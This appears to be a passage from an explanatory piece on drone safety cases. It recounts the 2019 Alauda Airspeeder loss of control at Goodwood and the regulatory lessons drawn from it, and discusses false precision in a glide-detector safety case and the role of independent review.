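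A regulator can also approve a safety case that describes the aircraft inaccurately. In July 2019 an Alauda Airspeeder, a large demonstration drone, went out of control at Goodwood in southern England. The AAIB found that the pilot's kill switch had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where flights wait to land at Gatwick Airport, then fell about 40 metres from occupied houses when its battery ran out. The drone was poorly built, and its safety case contained several untrue statements. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) had assessed the safety case and permitted the flights without inspecting the aircraft.

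The AAIB's recommendations are directly relevant to a learned failsafe. One, published by the CAA, is to evaluate in detail any drone that uses onboard systems to reduce major or worse risks. A later one, in the CAA's *AAIB investigation to Malloy Aeronautics T150 (UAS registration n/a)*, is for the regulator to ensure that a safety case adequately defines each safety feature it relies on and includes the procedures for using it. For the glide detector, the safety case would cover the gate's conditions, the power check, and what the pilot does when the detector is unavailable.

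False precision is a subtler problem. Gohar and colleagues give the example of a drone that someone calls safe because the forecast gusts are 17.9 metres per second and its limit is 18. The glide case has a similar weakness because its 0.2 percent for shared causes is a judgement that looks like a measurement. If the true figure is 0.5 percent, unhandled failures rise from 1 to 1.3 percent and the top claim is false. Confidence can also shrink as claims accumulate. If six claims each hold with 95 percent confidence, the confidence that all six hold could be as low as 70 percent. The author can respond by marking each number as measured, calculated or assumed, and by showing how far each could change before the top claim fails.

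Independent review is the main reply to all three criticisms, but how well it works depends on what the reviewers do. Urban Air Mobility News reports that after the Airspeeder accident, the CAA replaced its "tick box" audits with team audits that include peer review and judge the substance of a safety case. Reviewers could treat a list of defeaters as another checklist. They would learn more about the glide case by choosing a claim themselves, tracing it to the raw flight logs, and watching someone stop the engine.
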